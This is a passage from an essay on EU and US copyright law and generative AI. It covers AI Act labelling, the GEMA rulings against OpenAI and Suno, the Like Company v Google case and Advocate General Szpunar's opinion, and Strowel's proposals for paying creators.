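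The EU took that route. Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and a later amending law deferred only certain duties, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). Providers must mark synthetic text, images, video and audio in a machine-readable format, according to *AI Act update* by FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and nobody has to label outputs from before August, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Those who use AI to make deepfakes, or to write published text on matters of public interest, have a separate duty to disclose it. Usercentrics' *EU AI Act* mentions an exception where a human reviews the content before publication. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher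 (FEDIL).

A machine-readable mark would give the video maker accused of copying useful evidence that an AI system had produced the music. It would not prove that the music has no author, because the system may apply the same mark to an AI-assisted track. The claimant would then have to explain what she contributed.

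## Outputs that reproduce or imitate the works a model was trained on

An output can infringe copyright in an earlier work whether or not the output is itself protected by copyright. In the 2022 study, Strowel and his co-authors name two conditions for infringement. The output must take original elements from the earlier work, and it must do so through copying. Under *Infopaq*, eleven words may be enough to meet the first condition. Claimants can rarely prove copying directly, so they usually show that the defendant had access to the work. The copying can be unconscious, which matters for users of AI because they seldom know what the training data contained.

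Imitating a style is lawful, because a style is an idea. Of the team's 51 respondents, 24 thought AI imitations of a style hurt artists more than human imitations do. This is plausible, since a human imitator has to learn the style and then make each picture, while a generator can supply thousands. But infringement depends on what the imitator took from the work, not on how much income the artist lost.

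Strowel and his co-authors also assumed that AI outputs do not normally replicate the works in the training data.

### Copies that nobody sees or hears

If that assumption holds, most of the copying takes place during development. EU law does not obviously exempt it. In *Infopaq*, the Court of Justice counted a scan, its conversion into searchable text, the stored extract and the printout as separate reproductions. In *Premier League* (2011), it extended the reproduction right to fragments of works that exist only briefly in a satellite decoder. Strowel and his co-authors objected that the Court looks at technical steps and ignores whether anyone is exploiting the work. They compared training with reading or listening, which copyright does not restrict, but conceded that the scale, impact and purpose of training may make it different.

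They saw a possible solution in *Pelham* (2019), where, to protect the freedom of the arts, the Court excluded unrecognisable samples from the record producer's right. By analogy, copying a song into a training set might not count as reproduction unless a recognisable part of the song appears in the output. The study's suggestion that the reproduction right might be "resized" rests on this reasoning.

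The team was unsure whether *Pelham* applied to copyright at all. *Mio/konektra* has since required recognisable elements in copyright too, but both cases were about finished products, and neither ruling exempts the copies a developer makes along the way. A 2019 EU directive instead permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material, and lets rightholders opt out unless the mining is for scientific research. If training copies were not reproductions, rightholders would have nothing to opt out of. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) takes the conventional view that training a language model involves reproductions, and relies on the mining exception to permit them.

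### Nine songs in ChatGPT

GEMA, the German collecting society for music, asked ChatGPT for lyrics by its members and got them back, sometimes word for word and sometimes slightly altered. It sued OpenAI over nine songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour, as Meese reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025).

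The court found that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics both in ChatGPT's answers and in the model itself. OpenAI argued that its model only strings together the most probable words, and that GEMA had not identified any specific data in the model that contained a lyric. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording but still lets a player reproduce it. It was enough that the model could generate the lyrics in recognisable form. GEMA also did not have to know what was in the training data. The judges compared the songs with the answers to simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", and concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics.

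Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argue that training as such is not reproduction, because it encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. Google funded their study, and they accept that more empirical evidence would be valuable. Their description may well fit most of what a model learns. It is much less convincing for a song whose words the model can reproduce on request, because the patterns then serve the same function as a stored text.

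GEMA sued over nine songs whose lyrics it had managed to retrieve from ChatGPT, so the songs do not show how often ChatGPT repeats its training data. The 2022 assumption may still be right about most outputs, but it gives a provider little protection because each recognisable lyric can infringe copyright by itself.

For outputs, the study's narrower reproduction right would lead to the same result as the Munich judgment, because anyone can read the lyrics in them. The two approaches would differ if OpenAI added a filter that stopped ChatGPT from displaying the lyrics. The narrower right would then arguably no longer cover the model, because no protected element would appear in any output, but the model might still contain a copy under the Munich court's reasoning.

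The judges also held that the text and data mining exception covers the copies that developers make while assembling a training set, but not the training that follows. Szpunar, by contrast, thinks the exception generally covers training. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) reports that OpenAI's case is under appeal and that GEMA won again in the same court on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. According to the law firm CMS, the court again found an infringement in the model as well as in the outputs. Bristows describes the judgment as the first in Europe to hold that training entirely outside the EU can still lead to liability under German copyright law.

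### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

An article can also appear in an output without the model having memorised it. Many chatbots search the web while they answer and base the reply on the pages they find, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice, is mainly about this technique. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, relies on the press publishers' right rather than on copyright. The 2019 directive introduced this related right, which covers the online use of press publications.

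The company's example is a July 2023 article about Kozsó, a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a summary, it added a special 25-metre pool and criticism of the plan, neither of which was in the article, as Rijo recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (2026).

Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. For outputs, he proposed that the reproduction right should depend on two factors (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). One is whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall.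 The other is whether the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Facts remain free to use, but a paraphrase can infringe. Rijo reports that, in Szpunar's view, the dolphin summary does not appear to meet the test. The details Gemini invented took the summary further from the article, though they also made it less accurate.

This test leaves publishers without a remedy for much of the harm they complain about. They fear that readers who get a summary will not visit the site, and a chatbot can cause that by restating every fact in different words. Szpunar accepts this result because the right protects the investment in a publication and should not give anyone a monopoly on the news.

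His opinion does not bind the Court, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation. The Court may say little about memorisation. Hong reported for Courthouse News that when a judge raised the risk at the hearing, Google's lawyer acknowledged that statistical systems cannot completely rule it out, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) urged the Court to be cautious. Strowel is not one of the comment's four authors.

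### Whether the provider or the user is liable

The Munich court held OpenAI liable for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers because OpenAI controlled the process. The judges accepted that a user who provokes an infringing output may take over that control, but they did not think a simple request for a song was enough. Suno also argued that its outputs were mainly due to GEMA's prompts, but it still lost on the outputs.

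Szpunar would hold the provider liable if the infringing uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. A provider with a good filter might therefore escape liability for an occasional infringing output. The filter would matter less under the Munich approach, because the provider still controls the system. Neither approach settles every case. For example, a user who types in half a lyric and asks for the rest has done more than make a simple request, but has not obviously manipulated the system.

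A user who publishes an infringing output makes a further use of the work, and the provider's liability does not excuse that use. According to Meese, GEMA has said it wants licence fees for training, for outputs and for such further uses.

### Three answers about one article

Suppose a newspaper's website reports on a drowning and a reader asks a chatbot about it. The report contains the sentence "The river gave back the bicycle first, then shoes, then nothing." If the chatbot repeats that sentence, it probably infringes the journalist's copyright, unless the exception for quotations applies. The choice and order of the words are creative, and anyone who had read the report would recognise them. Anyone is free to use the sentence "The council will meet on Tuesday evening to discuss the budget", although it is also eleven words long. The press publishers' right probably does not help the newspaper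 with either sentence, because the 2019 directive excludes very short extracts. The newspaper could still sue over the first sentence if the journalist had transferred her copyright to it.

The chatbot might instead paraphrase the report closely, opening with the bicycle, naming the victim only at the end and finishing on the same image. Copyright can protect this composition even if every sentence is new. For the newspaper's related right, Szpunar would also ask whether the paraphrase makes the original unnecessary. A plain account of who drowned, where and when would infringe neither right, even if readers never opened the report. But if the chatbot had bypassed a paywall to fetch the report, the copy it made in doing so could infringe.

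A story about a different river, written in the journalist's short, flat sentences, copies only her style, so she has no copyright claim. If the chatbot presented the story as hers, she might try to invoke her personality rights. GEMA made a similar claim about altered lyrics that ChatGPT attributed to real songwriters, and the Munich court dismissed only that part of its case.

### Strowel's proposal to pay creators

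The journalist cannot object to the imitation, although the model may have learnt her style from her articles. Strowel's later writings discuss using such material for training and paying for it. His 2023 editorial on scraping, subtitled "Theft of Intellectual Labor?", also covers the text and data mining exception and its opt-out. His 2025 *Pin Code* article considers how the law could get creators paid.

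Strowel argues that AI developers need human creators too. Low-quality generated content, or "AI slop", is spreading online, and models that train repeatedly on synthetic data risk "model collapse", a loss of quality and variety. The risk may be smaller than the term suggests. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whom Strowel cites, found that models can avoid collapse if developers add synthetic data to real data instead of replacing it. Developers would still need human work under that approach, which is the point Strowel relies on.

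Strowel proposes two changes to copyright law. One would make exclusive rights easier to exercise through a trusted technical infrastructure with standardised data about works and their owners, so that developers could find out whom to ask for a licence. The other would give authors and performers a right to remuneration that they cannot waive. Without it, a writer who has signed all her rights over to a publisher may get nothing when the publisher licenses her books for training. Strowel notes that Spanish, German and Belgian law already combine exclusive and remuneration rights for certain uses.

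The article outlines several ways to arrange payment. A statutory licence permits a use by law in return for payment. An extended collective licence lets a collecting society license the works of non-members too. The Spanish government opened a consultation on a draft decree on such licences for AI in November 2024. A levy on outputs would make AI providers pay for what their systems produce.

Strowel has a declared interest in the infrastructure because he co-founded Valunode, a company that plans to issue the kind of machine-readable certificates that easier licensing would require. His argument may still be right, but his interest is a reason to look for independent evidence that better data leads to more licences. The precedent he gives is discouraging, because systems for managing rights information have existed since the late 1990s and never came into wide use. He attributes this partly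 to their closed, private design.

Licensing also depends on bargaining power. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 premises about markets in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers can bargain, but Schrepel writes that no competition authority has found this. If publishers have little bargaining power, individual authors presumably have even less, which supports Strowel's case for a payment that creators cannot sign away.

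One objection to output-based levies is that they would charge for lawful outputs. A provider would have to pay for the story about the other river, although it contains nothing that belongs to the journalist. A defender of levies can reply that nobody could use the levy to forbid the story, so others could still use the style. EU law also lets states permit private copying if rightholders receive fair compensation, and many states fund this through a levy on devices, however each buyer uses them. But unlike private copying, many AI outputs do not reproduce protected works. A levy on outputs therefore needs another justification, such as the use of the works in training or the need to keep human creators in work. Strowel's argument about the supply of human material provides the second of these.

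Strowel wants collecting societies to manage the remuneration right, but admits that some have been opaque, inefficient or even corrupt. He proposes improving their governance at the same time. Better governance would not settle how to divide the levy when nobody can trace an output to particular works. Dividing it by past sales would be simple but would favour established names.

The 2025 proposal does not fit easily with the 2022 suggestion of a narrower reproduction right. If the right did not cover training copies, creators would have little to license to developers. A levy on outputs avoids this problem, because lawmakers could impose it regardless of what counts as a reproduction.

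### The US Copyright Office on training and market dilution

In May 2025 the US Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of the third part of its AI report, *Generative AI Training*. The Office, too, treats the copying of works for training as reproduction, and it thinks a model's parameters can be infringing copies if the model has memorised works. In the United States, however, whether training is lawful depends on fair use, which courts decide case by case. The Office expected only some training to qualify.

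Outputs affect that assessment. Safeguards that stop a model from repeating protected material help the developer's case. Retrieval is less likely to be transformative, and therefore less likely to be fair use, when a chatbot summarises news articles instead of linking to them. The Office is stricter here than Szpunar, who would allow a chatbot to relay the facts of an article it had obtained lawfully.

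The larger difference concerns style. Fair use depends partly on the effect on the market for the original works. The Office argued that AI can harm this market by flooding it with similar material, even if no output copies a particular work. It called this effect market dilution and said it could come from imitations of an author's style, but acknowledged that the theory was untested. A story in the journalist's style could be lawful as an output and still weaken the fair use defense of the developer who trained the model on her articles.

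The EU test for infringement does not take market dilution into account. The closest equivalent is the three-step test, which allows exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of works and do not unreasonably harm rightholders. Szpunar concludes that the text and data mining exception passes this test when it covers the training of language models, but he reserves the right to refine his views on training in later cases.

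The Office recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now, and considering extended collective licences in areas where it fails. Strowel also wants more licensing, but his remuneration right would apply even where the market works.
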